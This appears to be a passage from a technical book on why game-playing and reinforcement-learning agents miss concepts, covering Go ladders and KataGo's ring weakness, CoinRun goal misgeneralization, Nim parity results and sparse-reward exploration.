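Sandmann and colleagues suspected that Leela's network rejects some winning sacrifices because such positions never came up in training, but they did not test this by retraining it. Researchers have run that kind of experiment in Go and in CoinRun, a simple video game. They found concepts that strong agents lacked or ignored, added training situations that required those concepts, and measured how much the agents improved.

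### Ladders

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the points of a 19×19 grid. Stones never move, but a player captures a connected group by filling its last *liberty*, an empty point next to the group. At the end, each player scores every point they occupy or surround.

A ladder is a way to capture a fleeing group, and often the first tactic that beginners learn. Here is a short one on a 5×5 board, with Black to move:

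```
5  .  .  .  .  .
4  .  .  .  .  .
3  .  .  .  .  .
2  B  W  .  .  .
1  .  B  B  .  .
   a  b  c  d  e
```

Black plays b3, which leaves the white stone with one liberty, at c2. White extends to c2 and has two liberties, c3 and d2. Black takes d2, so White has to run to c3. The chase continues up the diagonal with Black c4, White d3, Black e3, White d4, Black d5, White e4. White has reached the edge, and the group's only liberty is e5. Black plays there and captures all six stones.

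If a white stone had been on d4 from the start, White's move to d3 would have connected to it. The group would then have had three liberties and escaped, leaving Black's scattered stones open to attack. On a full board, a ladder can last for dozens of moves and depend on one stone in the opposite corner. Yet it is easy to read, because each side has only one sensible move at every step.

AlphaGo Zero discovered openings, endgame play and the life and death of groups through self-play, but Silver and colleagues were surprised that it understood ladders only much later in training. In *ELF OpenGo*, Tian, Ma and colleagues (2019) studied this problem using their own version of AlphaZero for Go. A prototype of the program had won all 20 of its games against top professionals. They collected 100 difficult ladder positions from games on an online server and tested the program on them throughout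 a run of about 20 million self-play games. The mistake rate generally fell, but it rose when the researchers reduced the size of the weight adjustments, then fell again. The program still made mistakes late in training, even with 6,400 search simulations per move instead of 1,600.

Ladders are common in Go, so a shortage of them is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Tian and colleagues suspect the network's *convolutional* design, in which each layer combines information only from neighbouring points. Following a ladder across the board therefore takes many layers, and they think the network memorises particular ladders instead.

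Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, provide some support for this suspicion. They trained two networks on the same million human games. One was convolutional, and the other also had transformer blocks, which can pass information between any two points in a single step. A probe that predicted whether the fleeing stones would escape was right 59% of the time on the convolutional network and 80% on the mixed one. The researchers counted unsure predictions as errors, so the 59% can't be compared directly with chance. But because both networks trained on the same games, the difference between them must come from their design.

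KataGo, a leading open-source Go program, largely avoids the problem because its developer, David Wu, wrote a routine that finds ladders and marks them in the network's input. KataGo's skill with ladders is therefore not evidence that a program can learn about them from reward. *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025) still cites ELF OpenGo's ladder mistakes as an example of flaws in AlphaZero-style training.

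### KataGo's denser feedback

Another of Wu's changes left the learning to the network but gave it more feedback. As in chess, AlphaZero's value targets for a game of Go all restate one result. But the rules determine that result from the final owner of each point, so every finished game also contains 361 more specific answers. Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, trained KataGo to predict these owners and the final score, as well as the winner. The ownership part of the loss is

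−w Σ_l Σ_p o(l, p) log ô(l, p)

where o(l, p) is 1 if player p finally owns point l and 0 if not (or 0.5 if the players share it), ô(l, p) is the network's prediction, and w is a small constant.

Suppose the network gives White a 90% chance of owning each point in a corner that Black eventually takes. Before weighting, each of those points adds −log 0.1, or about 2.3, to the loss, while a point predicted correctly with 90% confidence adds only about 0.1. The weight updates therefore concentrate on that corner. If the network were trained only on the game's result, it would need many games to learn which part of the board had caused the defeat.

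Wu tested this in training runs of about two days. The full version reached 1,329 Elo, while a version without the ownership and score targets reached 1,139. With that gap, the full version would win about three games in four. The reduced version needed about 1.65 times as much training to reach the same strength. Of the six components that Wu removed in separate runs, these targets made the largest difference.

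Both runs had the same goal, so the more specific feedback accounts for the faster learning. However, the reduced version also kept improving, and Wu measured playing strength rather than particular concepts, so the result is compatible with both the strong and the limited reading.

### The ring that KataGo misjudges

Detailed feedback can only cover positions that occur in the training games. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) found a type of position that KataGo badly misjudged. They trained a second program, the *adversary*, to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. The adversary learned much like AlphaZero, except that it played against KataGo instead of itself and used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. Training it took about 14% of the computation used to train KataGo.

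The first adversary won by tricking KataGo into passing too early, which the researchers prevented with a hand-written rule. The next one got KataGo to form a ring of stones around a small enemy group, and then surrounded the ring from outside. This simplified example has White to move:

```
.  W  W  W  W  W  .
W  B  B  B  B  B  W
W  B  W  W  W  B  W
W  B  W  .  W  B  W
W  B  W  W  .  B  W
W  B  B  B  B  B  W
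.  W  W  W  W  W  .
```

The black ring has one liberty, the empty point in its lower right interior. White plays there and captures all 16 stones. A human player can see the danger by counting liberties. For most of the game, KataGo typically predicted with over 99% confidence that it would win, and it often changed its prediction only one move before losing the ring.

The adversary won all 1,048 of its games against KataGo playing without search. When KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move, which makes it much stronger than any human, the adversary won over 95% of games. When KataGo searched 10 million positions per move, the adversary still won 72% of 50 games. Amateurs can beat the adversary, so it did not win by playing Go well. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the attack from the adversary's games and used it to beat a top-ranked KataGo bot more than 90% of the time.

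Wu hypothesises that the network counts liberties by passing information from stone to stone. In a ring, the information comes back to where it started, so the network may count the same liberties repeatedly and rate the group as safe. Wang and colleagues found a few channels in layer 26 whose activations differed sharply between a ring and the same position with one stone changed to break the ring. This fits a problem specific to rings but doesn't confirm that the network miscounts. KataGo's input also marks groups with three or fewer liberties, so a miscount alone does not easily explain why it often detected the danger so late.

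### Why self-play seldom produces rings

Rings like this are very uncommon in normal play, according to Wang and colleagues. Self-play probably makes the shortage worse, because the same network plays both sides. If the network rates rings as safe, the attacker won't aim for one, its search will spend few simulations on moves that threaten one, and the defender has no reason to avoid forming one. A ring that forms by chance may then survive because neither side's search explores the capture much. That result trains the value output to rate rings as safe, and the ownership target reinforces the same mistake.

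The adversary could escape this cycle because it had its own network and a fixed opponent. Whenever KataGo failed to defend a ring, the adversary won and learned to rate the attack more highly. Human opponents had not exposed the weakness either, although professionals and amateurs had used KataGo since 2019. A program can therefore play better than any human champion without having learned a concept that its opponents never make it use.

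### Attempts to repair the weakness

In December 2022, Wu began starting about 0.08% of KataGo's self-play games from positions with rings. He had spent hours preparing contrasting examples, such as the same ring with different numbers of liberties. He kept the goal and the learning method the same. By May 2023, KataGo with a moderate amount of search beat the original adversary in all 400 games. This supports the limited reading, because the defence appeared once training included situations that required it.

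However, KataGo had not learned a general concept of when a ring is in danger. Wang and colleagues trained their adversary further against the repaired version, and it began winning again with slightly different rings. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) did the same with later versions, which had received more than twice as much of the repair training. They also tried two other defences. In one, they alternated between training an adversary and retraining KataGo against it for nine rounds. In the other, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a transformer trained from scratch by self-play.

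| Defended program | Positions searched per move | Wins for a newly trained ring adversary |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo with ring positions, May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo with ring positions, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo with ring positions, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of retraining | 65,536 | 42% |
| Transformer trained by self-play | 65,536 | 78% |

Every defence left KataGo or its replacement open to some form of the attack, but these percentages can't be used to rank the defences, because the adversaries had different amounts of training. After the nine rounds, KataGo could beat the eight earlier adversaries but could not reliably beat the ninth. The new attacks varied the size and position of the ring and the shape of the group inside it. Tseng and colleagues note that these differences hardly matter to a human defender, who counts liberties in each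 case.

Retraining did make attacks harder. One new adversary won 81% of games against the nine-round version when it searched 512 positions per move, but only 4% when it searched 4,096. Tseng and colleagues think that training against a large enough collection of attacks might solve the problem. Years of ordinary self-play had not taught KataGo to defend rings, so if it needs more optimization pressure, as a defender of the strong reading could argue from these results, that pressure would have to come from games that contain rings.

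The transformer's losses are evidence against the idea that convolution causes the weakness. Tseng and colleagues consider self-play a likely remaining cause. But Ju and colleagues trained a convolutional network on human games, and it still lost to the original adversary in 70% of games that began with a ring already on the board. Human games presumably contain few such rings too, so the shared cause may be a lack of examples rather than self-play itself. Ju and colleagues' mixed network lost only 24% of these games, but they did not train a new adversary against it, and earlier repairs had failed against newly trained adversaries.

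### CoinRun: a coin that was always in the same place

Rings were rare in Go training, whereas CoinRun's training levels never separated the intended goal, collecting a coin, from the simpler goal of reaching the far right. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced the game to test whether agents can handle new levels. The player starts at the left of a level and has to dodge enemies and pits to collect the coin. A program generates the levels at random but always puts the coin at the far right.

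In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents on CoinRun levels with the coin at the end, giving a reward of 10 for the coin and 0 for everything else. They then moved the coin to random places. The agents still avoided obstacles skilfully, but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

The reward could not have prevented this. Let R be the reward for touching the coin and R′ an imaginary reward for reaching the right-hand end. On the training levels, any sequence of actions that earns one also earns the other at the same moment, so for every policy π

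E[R | π] = E[R′ | π]

Training with either reward would produce the same weight updates. The behaviour the agent learns then depends on which is easier to learn with its network and learning method, and moving right seems easier than locating a coin.

Some agents collect a moved coin fairly often, which can make them look more successful than they are. *CoinRun* (2023), a follow-up study, trained an agent on 100,000 levels with the coin at the right. The agent got the coin in 59.1% of test levels where it was elsewhere, but a baseline agent, used to estimate how often an agent picks up the coin in passing, got it in 55.5%. The small difference may just mean that the first agent was better at avoiding hazards.

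Langosco and colleagues found that agents pursued the coin much more reliably when it was placed randomly in just 2% of training levels, and further variation helped more. If an agent that ignores the coin misses it in about 45% of those levels, as the follow-up's baseline suggests, it loses less than 1% of the total reward. That loss was apparently enough for agents to learn to pursue the coin. In another replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah and colleagues, 2022) reports that spreading the coin over the rightmost 20% of each level taught the agent to find it anywhere.

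The amount of variation needed depends on the task. Langosco and colleagues also trained agents to find a piece of cheese in a maze. When the cheese was always in the upper right corner, the agents learned to go to that corner. Varying its position within a small area near the corner made location an imperfect guide, but the agents kept relying on it until the area was quite large.

### Testing the diversity hypothesis

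An agent that runs past the coin may still encode it. *Understanding RL Vision* (Hilton and colleagues, 2020) examined a network trained on the original CoinRun, with the coin at the far right. One layer contained features that responded to particular objects, such as enemies, buzzsaws and coins. In one case, a yellow-brown shape in the background next to a wall activated the coin feature, and the network's predicted chance of success rose from 95% to 98%.

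The researchers edited the network's weights to test whether it used some of these features. After they made it largely blind to the buzzsaw feature, it failed 12.8% of levels because of buzzsaws, up from 0.4%, while its other failures hardly changed. They did not report the same test for the coin, so the coin feature may affect the prediction of success without guiding the agent's movement. Langosco and colleagues found a similar split in their own agents, where the part that predicts reward and the part that chooses actions learned different substitutes for the coin.

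Hilton and colleagues noticed that the interpretable features represented objects, whose arrangement CoinRun randomises. They proposed the *diversity hypothesis*, which holds that interpretable features tend to form at a given level of abstraction, such as that of objects, if and only if the training data are diverse enough at that level. Without diversity, a network can memorise its training cases instead of learning features that generalise. The researchers do not expect diversity always to be enough, because a feature must also be relevant to the task.

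They tested the idea by training networks on different numbers of levels. Two researchers then rated how consistently eight features responded to sensible objects. The table averages the results over two networks for each number of levels.

| Training levels | New levels completed | Features rated interpretable |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 20% |
| 1,000 | 74% | 14% |
| 10,000 | 97% | 68% |
| 100,000 | 99% | 84% |

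The network trained on 100 levels seemed to have memorised how long each level lasted, and its features responded to irrelevant background objects. But the ratings were subjective. They ranged from 4% to 53% for the 100-level networks, and the raters could sometimes guess how many levels a network had trained on. The researchers call the hypothesis "highly unproven".

Langosco's results show that the kind of diversity matters. If the coin is always at the right-hand end, agents can train on many thousands of different levels and still learn nothing that separates the two. Varying the layout of the levels was not enough to make agents pursue the coin. This doesn't refute the hypothesis, which concerns features rather than goals, and the original CoinRun network did have a coin feature.

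The Go results agree with the "only if" half of the hypothesis. KataGo trained on millions of varied games, but few of them contained rings, and it did not learn to judge rings reliably. The results fit the "if" half less well. Ladders are common, varied and important, yet ELF OpenGo never fully mastered them. KataGo still failed on new rings after nine rounds of retraining on many different rings, in games where misjudging them meant losing. These studies mostly measured play and did not look for interpretable features, so they test the hypothesis only indirectly.

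Adding a few varied examples worked much better in CoinRun than in Go. A likely reason is that a coin looks the same wherever it is, so a network that already detects coins only has to learn to move towards them. In Go, whether a ring is safe depends on liberties scattered along its length and on the groups inside and outside it. A network can lower its training error by learning the shapes of the rings it was trained on, without learning a way to count liberties that works for all rings.

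## Nim: a simple rule that AlphaZero-style training fails to learn

KataGo seemed to learn particular rings rather than a general rule, but this is hard to confirm in Go because nobody can calculate the true winner of most positions. In Nim, a much simpler game, a short calculation gives the winner of every position. The calculation depends on parity, and AlphaZero-style programs learn it badly.

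### The rule for winning

Nim starts with several heaps of counters. On each turn, a player removes one or more counters from a single heap, and whoever takes the last counter wins.

To find out who is winning, write the heap sizes in binary and count the ones in each column. The *nim-sum* has a 1 in every column with an odd count and a 0 in every column with an even count. Here is the calculation for the position [1, 3, 5, 5, 9]:

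```
          8s  4s  2s  1s
1          0   0   0   1
3          0   0   1   1
5          0   1   0   1
5          0   1   0   1
9          1   0   0   1
nim-sum    1   0   1   1   (= 11)
```

With perfect play, the player to move loses exactly when the nim-sum is zero. Every move changes at least one binary digit of a single heap's size, so it turns a zero nim-sum into a nonzero one. When the nim-sum is nonzero, some move makes it zero. The empty board has a nim-sum of zero, so a player who leaves a nim-sum of zero after every turn eventually takes the last counter.

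A winning move shrinks a heap of size x to x ⊕ s, where s is the nim-sum and ⊕ flips the binary digits of x wherever s has a 1. With s = 11, a heap of 1 would become 10, a heap of 3 would become 8, a heap of 5 would become 14, and the heap of 9 would become 2. Only the heap of 9 gets smaller, so the only winning move is to take seven counters from it.

Now suppose someone covers that heap. The four visible heaps have a nim-sum of 2, so the player to move loses if the covered heap holds two counters and wins if it holds any other number. If every size from 0 to 15 is equally likely, the chance of losing is 1 in 16. It would still be 1 in 16 if the visible heaps had any other sizes up to 15, so they give no information about the winner. In chess, a player who is a queen ahead on most of the board is probably winning. A network can start from a rough estimate like this and improve it, but in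 Nim a calculation that leaves out one heap provides no such estimate.

### Champions and experts

In *Impartial Games*, Zhou and Riis (2022) trained AlphaZero-style programs on Nim. The study appeared in the journal *Machine Learning* in 2026. They distinguish two levels of mastery. A *champion* gets the best possible result from the standard starting position against any opponent. An *expert* finds a best move in every legal position.

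In a game with one heap of two counters and 100 heaps of one, the first player wins by taking both counters from the heap of two, because every later move has to take exactly one counter. A program can therefore become a champion by memorising one move. If some of the single counters are gone but the heap of two remains, the winning move is to take both counters from that heap when the number of single counters left is even, and one when it is odd. Unlike the champion, an expert has to compute the parity of up to 100 bits.

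By this standard KataGo is neither, since the ring attacks beat it from the normal starting position.

### Results on five, six and seven heaps

The program followed AlphaZero's training loop. Its network was an LSTM, which reads its input one item at a time and keeps a memory of earlier items. The input listed each counter as 1 if it was still on the board and 0 if it was gone, with a marker between heaps. The program learned each board size separately.

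The nim-sum shows which player can win from any position, so Zhou and Riis could check how often the value output predicted the winner correctly. They tested every position on the five-heap board and 10,000 random positions on each of the other boards. The last column of the table gives the share of all positions that the player to move can win, calculated by counting those with a nonzero nim-sum.

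| Starting heaps | Possible positions | Simulations per move | Value accuracy | Positions won for the player to move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 3, 5, 7, 9 | 3,840 | 50 | about 90% | 90.0% |
| The same plus 11 | 46,080 | 60 | just over 60% | 92.5% |
| The same plus 11 and 13 | 645,120 | 100 | about 50% | 93.6% |

Zhou and Riis compare these accuracies with coin-flipping, but a program that always predicted a win for the player to move would score as high as the five-heap network and much higher than the other two. The five-heap network's 90% accuracy is therefore weak evidence that it learned the rule. The network did learn something, because at the start of the game it rated the winning move at 0.97 and a losing alternative at −0.89.

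The low scores on the larger boards probably come from the value targets, since weak players often lose positions they could have won. If the results look nearly random, the network can fit them by predicting values close to zero, and the sign of such a value means little. At the start of the seven-heap game, the network did predict a value close to zero for every move.

The policy results don't have this baseline problem. Zhou and Riis measured how often the policy's top choice was a winning move. On five heaps it was far more accurate than a random policy, but on seven heaps the two were almost equally accurate.

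Meanwhile, the programs got better at beating their own earlier versions, although with seven heaps this progress stalled after about 420 rounds of training. Beating earlier versions measures champion-level skill, which can keep improving while the program is still far from being an expert.

### A winning move that the search hardly tried

Even on five heaps, the program badly misjudged some positions. In the position [1, 3, 5, 5, 9], its policy gave a 97.4% probability to taking eight counters from the last heap, which loses. The value output correctly rated the resulting position as lost for the program, so more search should have helped. But after more than four million simulations, the search had visited the winning move only about nine times (0.00021% of its visits), and only once in the first 65,536 simulations.

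The search rarely tried the winning move because its exploration bonus depends on the policy's probability for a move, and the policy gave this one less than 0.2%. The few visits must also have returned poor estimates, because the moves with the highest policy probabilities all looked lost, and a good estimate would have shifted the search to the winning move.

Search did correct the policy in the six-heap position [1, 3, 3, 5, 4, 10], where the only winning move is to take the whole last heap. The policy preferred several losing moves, but it gave its top choice a probability of only 47.4%, which left search more room to explore other moves. The winning move received 0.29% of the visits after 1,024 simulations, 53.7% after 65,536 and 99.1% after four million. At the start of the seven-heap game, the policy was nearly uniform and the values were uninformative. Search did not settle on any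 winning move there after four million simulations.

Parity also matters in some chess endgames, where having to move is a disadvantage and players try to pass the turn to their opponent. Zhou and Riis tested Leela on a chess position that works like a small variant of Nim. Leela's policy gave 50.4% of the probability to a losing pawn move and 20.7% to the winning move, but its search found the winning move almost immediately. The value output had rated that move correctly, so it could guide the search.

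### Two controls

To find out whether the network or the self-play training was at fault, Zhou and Riis replaced the network with two lookup tables that stored move probabilities and a value for each position on the five-heap board. A lookup table can represent any function, but it can't generalise, because learning about one position never changes the entry for another.

With the same search and settings, the tables reached about 80% accuracy for both moves and values. They chose winning moves about twice as often as the network, which suggests that self-play supplied good move targets and the network failed to learn from them. For values, the network was slightly more accurate than the table, at about 90%, so those results don't support the same conclusion. Zhou and Riis suggest that values are easier to generalise than moves. A general tendency to predict wins would also help a network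 on positions the table had never updated.

This control used only the five-heap board, not the larger boards where the network did worst, so it doesn't show whether self-play would have supplied good targets on seven heaps.

The second control kept the network and the five starting heaps but removed parity from the game. In this *partisan* version, one player could take counters only from the first, third and fifth heaps, and the other only from the second and fourth. A player lost when they had no counters left to take. The best strategy is to take one counter at a time, because this preserves the most future turns. The policy learned this strategy within ten training iterations.

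This shows that the training code and the board format can work. But the partisan game is also easier in another way, because taking one counter is right in every position, so a network could follow that rule while ignoring almost everything on the board. A stronger control would be a game without parity in which the best move still depends on all the heaps.

### How far the Nim results reach

The experiments were small. The LSTM had 128 hidden units, and the search used at most 100 simulations per move, compared with AlphaZero's 800. If the seven-heap program played 100 games in each of about 500 rounds, it played about 50,000 games, while AlphaZero's chess run used 44 million. Someone who holds the strong reading can reasonably reply that the program needed more training.

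Zhou and Riis say they did not try to prove that AlphaZero-style programs can never master Nim. They also point out that their network treats the order of the heaps as meaningful, although it makes no difference to the game, and that a network that ignored the order might learn faster.

AlphaZero-style programs also play imperfectly in games without parity. *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (2026) tested AlphaZero-style training on Connect Four and Chomp, and the resulting programs played both games strongly but not perfectly. In Chomp, players take turns removing a square from a grid together with every square above and to the right of it, and whoever takes the poisoned corner square loses. Chomp is an *impartial game*, meaning that both players always have the same moves available, and every position in such a game is equivalent to a Nim heap of some size. To win, a player has to leave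 positions equivalent to an empty heap, which the programs did not do consistently. They also made mistakes in Connect Four, so missed winning moves alone cannot show that parity is the cause.

### Why parity gives gradient descent so little to follow

The argument that parity makes Nim hard to learn is partly mathematical. *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah, 2017) studies a network that has to learn a hidden parity rule. Each input is a random string of d bits, and its label is +1 if a secret subset of the positions contains an even number of ones and −1 if it contains an odd number. There are 2^d possible subsets, each defining a different rule, and any two of these rules give the same label on exactly half of all strings.

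Let F_h(w) be the network's average loss when its weights are w and the true rule is h. Gradient descent can find h only if the gradient ∇F_h(w) differs from one rule to another. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues measure how much it differs by its variance over a randomly chosen rule, and prove that

E_h ‖∇F_h(w) − E_h′ ∇F_h′(w)‖² ≤ G(w)² / 2^d

where G(w) bounds how strongly the network's output responds to changes in its weights. The bound holds for any network design, because it comes from the rules themselves. If a function of the input has an average square of 1, its squared correlations with all 2^d parity rules add up to 1. The average squared correlation is therefore only 1/2^d, and the gradient depends on the rule through correlations of this kind.

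With 30 bits there are 1,073,741,824 possible rules, so the part of the gradient that depends on the rule is typically at most G/32,768 in size, where 32,768 is the square root of the number of rules. In practice, a program estimates the gradient from a sample of n examples, which can introduce a random error of about G/√n. Each step could need around a billion examples to make this error as small as the part that depends on the rule.

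In the experiment, with inputs of about 30 bits, a network with one hidden layer did not do visibly better than guessing. The network was large enough to compute any of the rules, and a program that uses algebra instead of gradient descent can work out the rule from a number of examples roughly proportional to the number of bits. In the terms introduced for chess, the labels contained plenty of information about the rule but almost no learnable signal for gradient descent.

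*Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (2020) points out that the bound is strong evidence, but not proof, that ordinary gradient descent must fail. A suitably designed algorithm can reconstruct the rule from gradients on individual examples. The bound also concerns a secret rule chosen at random, whereas Nim's rule is always the same. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues note that a suitable LSTM can learn the parity of all the bits when the rule is fixed in advance.

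### Fixed parity rules and the choice of starting weights

*Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks* (Shoshani and Shamir, 2025) studies how networks with one hidden layer learn a fixed parity rule. Such a network can compute the parity of k bits exactly with k + 1 hidden units. But if its starting weights are drawn from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution and training adds a little random noise to each step, the number of gradient descent steps needed to make meaningful progress grows exponentially with k. This holds for every parity rule with enough relevant bits, including the parity of the whole string.

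The theorem has limited relevance to Nim. If the starting weights have a standard deviation of 1 and the network is large enough to compute the rule, the guarantee covers only parities of more than a thousand bits. But on the seven-heap board, the last digit of the nim-sum is the parity of at most 49 counters. The theorem also assumes random strings, a particular loss function and a simple network, while Zhou and Riis trained an LSTM on positions from self-play.

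Changing only the starting weights can make the same rule learnable. *Learning High-Degree Parities* (Abbe, Cornacchia and colleagues, 2024) proves that a network with one hidden layer can learn the parity of all d bits perfectly, in a number of steps that grows polynomially with d, if each hidden weight starts at exactly +1 or −1.

To see why, write each bit as +1 or −1, so that the parity of the string is the product of its bits. Before training, a hidden unit adds up d terms, each a bit times a weight of +1 or −1, so each term is also +1 or −1. If m of the terms are −1, the sum is d − 2m. The sum therefore determines m, and whether m is odd or even gives the parity of the string, up to a sign that depends only on the weights. Gaussian weights give no such count, and Abbe and colleagues proved that training from them does no better than guessing unless it runs for exponentially long. The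 parity of the whole string is still learnable after small random changes of about 1/d to the ±1 weights.

This result is evidence against any general claim that neural networks cannot learn parity. But it gives little support to the strong reading, because the ±1 weights happen to suit this rule, and more training from ordinary weights is a poor substitute for them.

### Conditions that make parity learnable

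Parity is easier to learn when fewer bits are relevant. According to Abbe and colleagues, gradient descent can learn the parity of k bits out of d from roughly d^(k−1) examples, ignoring smaller factors. With 30 bits, that is about 900 examples when three are relevant, 810,000 when five are, and 656 billion when nine are.

It also helps if the target rewards partial solutions, a structure theorists call a *staircase*. Suppose the label is x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃, with each bit written as +1 or −1. The last term is a three-bit parity, but x₁ alone correlates with the label. A network can learn x₁ first, then build x₁x₂ from it, and then the full product. If the label were x₁x₂x₃ alone, neither x₁ nor x₁x₂ would correlate with it, so learning them first would not improve the network's predictions. Chess may resemble a staircase, with material as an early step and king safety as a later one.

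Biased inputs help for a similar reason. If each bit is +1 in 90% of examples, its average is 0.8. A five-bit parity then has a correlation of 0.8⁴, or 0.41, with each relevant bit and 0.8⁶, or 0.26, with each irrelevant bit. With unbiased bits, both correlations would be zero and could not be used to identify the relevant bits. Bias is much less useful for long parities, because the correlation for a relevant bit in a 30-bit parity would be only 0.8²⁹, or 0.0015. *Learning Parities with Neural Networks* (Daniely and Malach, 2020) analyses learning from training data that mixes two input distributions.

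Feedback on intermediate steps can make an even larger difference. In another experiment, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues gave a network several images, each showing a line that sloped up or down. The label was whether the number of upward slopes was even or odd. Training on this label alone worked for one or two images and failed completely for three. When the network also received the correct slope for each image, it learned quickly with three or more images, in at most an eighth as many training steps. KataGo's ownership targets help in a similar way.

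Self-play in Nim offers some of these advantages. Positions near the end of a game contain few counters, so a program could start with these easy cases and work up to harder ones. But the value targets contain many errors while the players are weak. Zhou and Riis report that in earlier experiments, described in *Exploring Parity Challenges in Reinforcement Learning through Curriculum Learning with Noisy Labels* (2023), a modest share of wrong labels was enough to reduce a network to guessing on strings of moderate length.

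Self-play also provides no feedback on the intermediate steps of calculating the nim-sum. A player can calculate it one heap at a time by keeping a running total s and replacing it with s ⊕ x for each heap x. An LSTM could keep such a total, but neither the policy target nor the value target gives the correct total after each heap.

### What a network cannot represent and what it cannot learn

Zhou and Riis found a failure of learning, although they call parity a "representational bottleneck". They chose an LSTM because, in theory, it can represent parity perfectly. Shoshani and Shamir's network can represent it too, but in both cases training fails to find suitable weights.

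*Overcoming a Learning Bottleneck in Impartial Games* (Riis, 2024, revised 2026) proves a limit on what a more restricted kind of network can represent. Its number of layers stays fixed as the board grows, its units output only 0 or 1, and its weights and thresholds come from a fixed, limited range. The proof shows that circuits in the class AC⁰ can imitate any such network. These circuits combine AND, OR and NOT gates in a fixed number of layers, and the number of gates grows only polynomially with the input. By a classical theorem, they cannot compute the parity of arbitrarily long strings.

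Therefore, no network of this kind can find the winning move in every Nim position on boards of every size. In the example with one heap of two and many single counters, choosing the right move means computing a parity. Training cannot overcome this limit, because suitable weights do not exist. But the theorem doesn't cover ordinary networks, whose thresholds can grow with the input, and it doesn't rule out success on any particular board. So it cannot explain why the LSTM failed on seven heaps.

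### Adding the previous position

Based on the theorem, one way to make the problem easier is to give the network the positions before and after the opponent's move. If a player leaves a nim-sum of zero and the opponent changes one heap from x to x′, the new nim-sum is x ⊕ x′, which depends only on the heap that changed. The network can therefore find the winning reply by comparing the two positions, without computing a parity over the whole board.

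For example, taking seven counters from [1, 3, 5, 5, 9] leaves [1, 3, 5, 5, 2], which has a nim-sum of zero. If the opponent then reduces the first heap of five to three, the nim-sum becomes 5 ⊕ 3 = 6. The player now needs a heap that gets smaller when the same binary digits are flipped. The other heap of five becomes 5 ⊕ 6 = 3, so taking two counters from it restores the nim-sum to zero.

Riis tested this idea on boards with 20 heaps of up to 15 counters. He created a million examples, each by making a random move from a position with a nim-sum of zero. The networks had to choose a reply that restored the nim-sum to zero, and during training they were given all the correct replies. One network saw only the current position, while the other also saw the previous one. Both had two hidden layers of 256 units.

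The network given only the current position chose a correct reply in 7.5% to 8.1% of test cases throughout training. This is close to guessing, since about ten of the roughly 150 legal moves on a typical board win. The network given both positions reached 53.8% after 23 passes through the training data, 98.9% after 67, and 99.998% by pass 178.

The model learned in stages. After 23 passes, nearly all of its 46,206 mistakes were wrong only in the last binary digit of the required change. Riis doesn't know why that digit took longer, and the experiment used a single random seed, so the stages might not appear in other runs.

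The network's failure when given only the current position is cleaner evidence about learnability than the self-play results, because every training label was correct and exploration played no part. Both networks also had the same goal. The current position already determines which replies win, so the previous position adds no information about them. Including it puts the information in a form that the network can learn to use, as we would expect under the limited reading.

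However, the second network learned a narrower method than computing the nim-sum. The method works only if the previous position had a nim-sum of zero, so the network cannot find the first winning move from an arbitrary position. Its training examples also came from a program that already knew the rule, and Riis leaves open whether self-play alone would discover the method. *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* gives some reason to doubt it, because supplying earlier positions did not by itself lead to perfect play in Chomp. But Chomp is only loosely comparable to Nim. A move in Nim changes only one heap, while a move in Chomp can remove squares from many rows at once, so comparing two Chomp positions doesn't give the winning reply by a simple calculation like the one in Nim.

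## Montezuma's Revenge and Rubik's Cube: goals almost never reached by chance

In Nim, every self-play game produced a result, but the network learned little from those results. Other tasks are so hard that an untrained agent fails every attempt and has no reward to learn from. Researchers have made several such tasks learnable without changing the goal, so these cases help show what an agent needs besides a reward for reaching its goal.

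### Why failure alone teaches an agent nothing

Policy-gradient methods, which include REINFORCE and the method that trained the Sokoban agents, change a network's weights after N attempts in proportion to

(1/N) Σ Rᵢ ∇ log π(τᵢ)

Here τᵢ is the sequence of actions in attempt i, Rᵢ is the reward it earned, and ∇ log π(τᵢ) has the same role as in the Sokoban formula. If every Rᵢ is zero, the sum is zero and the weights stay the same. Subtracting a predicted reward, as in Sokoban, doesn't help, because the network soon learns to predict zero. Chess also gives only one reward per game, but every self-play game ends in a result that can be used to label all its positions.

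Suppose an agent has to make 20 choices between two actions and earns a reward only if all 20 are correct. An agent that chooses at random succeeds on average once in 2²⁰ (1,048,576) attempts. After 100,000 attempts, there is still a 91% chance that it has never succeeded and so has learned nothing.

The average update over all possible attempts is not exactly zero. It equals

P(success) × average of ∇ log π(τ) over the successful attempts

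so someone who holds the strong reading can say that an agent with enough attempts will eventually learn. But each extra choice doubles the number of attempts, and a task with 40 choices would need about a trillion. The first success is the hardest to get. If it raises the probability of each correct choice from 50% to 55%, the agent will then succeed once in about 156,000 attempts. A smaller reward after every five correct choices would help far more, because the agent would earn its first one after about 32 attempts.

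### Montezuma's Revenge and the search for novelty

Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game, comes close to this situation. The player explores a pyramid whose first level has 24 rooms. To earn the first reward, the player has to climb down a ladder, jump to a pole and then to a platform, climb down again, jump over an enemy, and climb another ladder to a key. According to *Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning* (2017), an early agent called DQN, which explored by taking occasional random actions, scored 0 after 200 million frames of play.

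Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, gave their agent an *exploration bonus*, an extra reward for reaching unfamiliar situations. The bonus for a screen x is

i(x) = ‖f̂(x) − f(x)‖²

where f is a network with random weights that never change, and f̂ is a second network that learns to imitate f on the screens the agent has seen. The output of f has no meaning in the game. It is useful only because f̂ imitates it well on familiar screens and badly on new ones.

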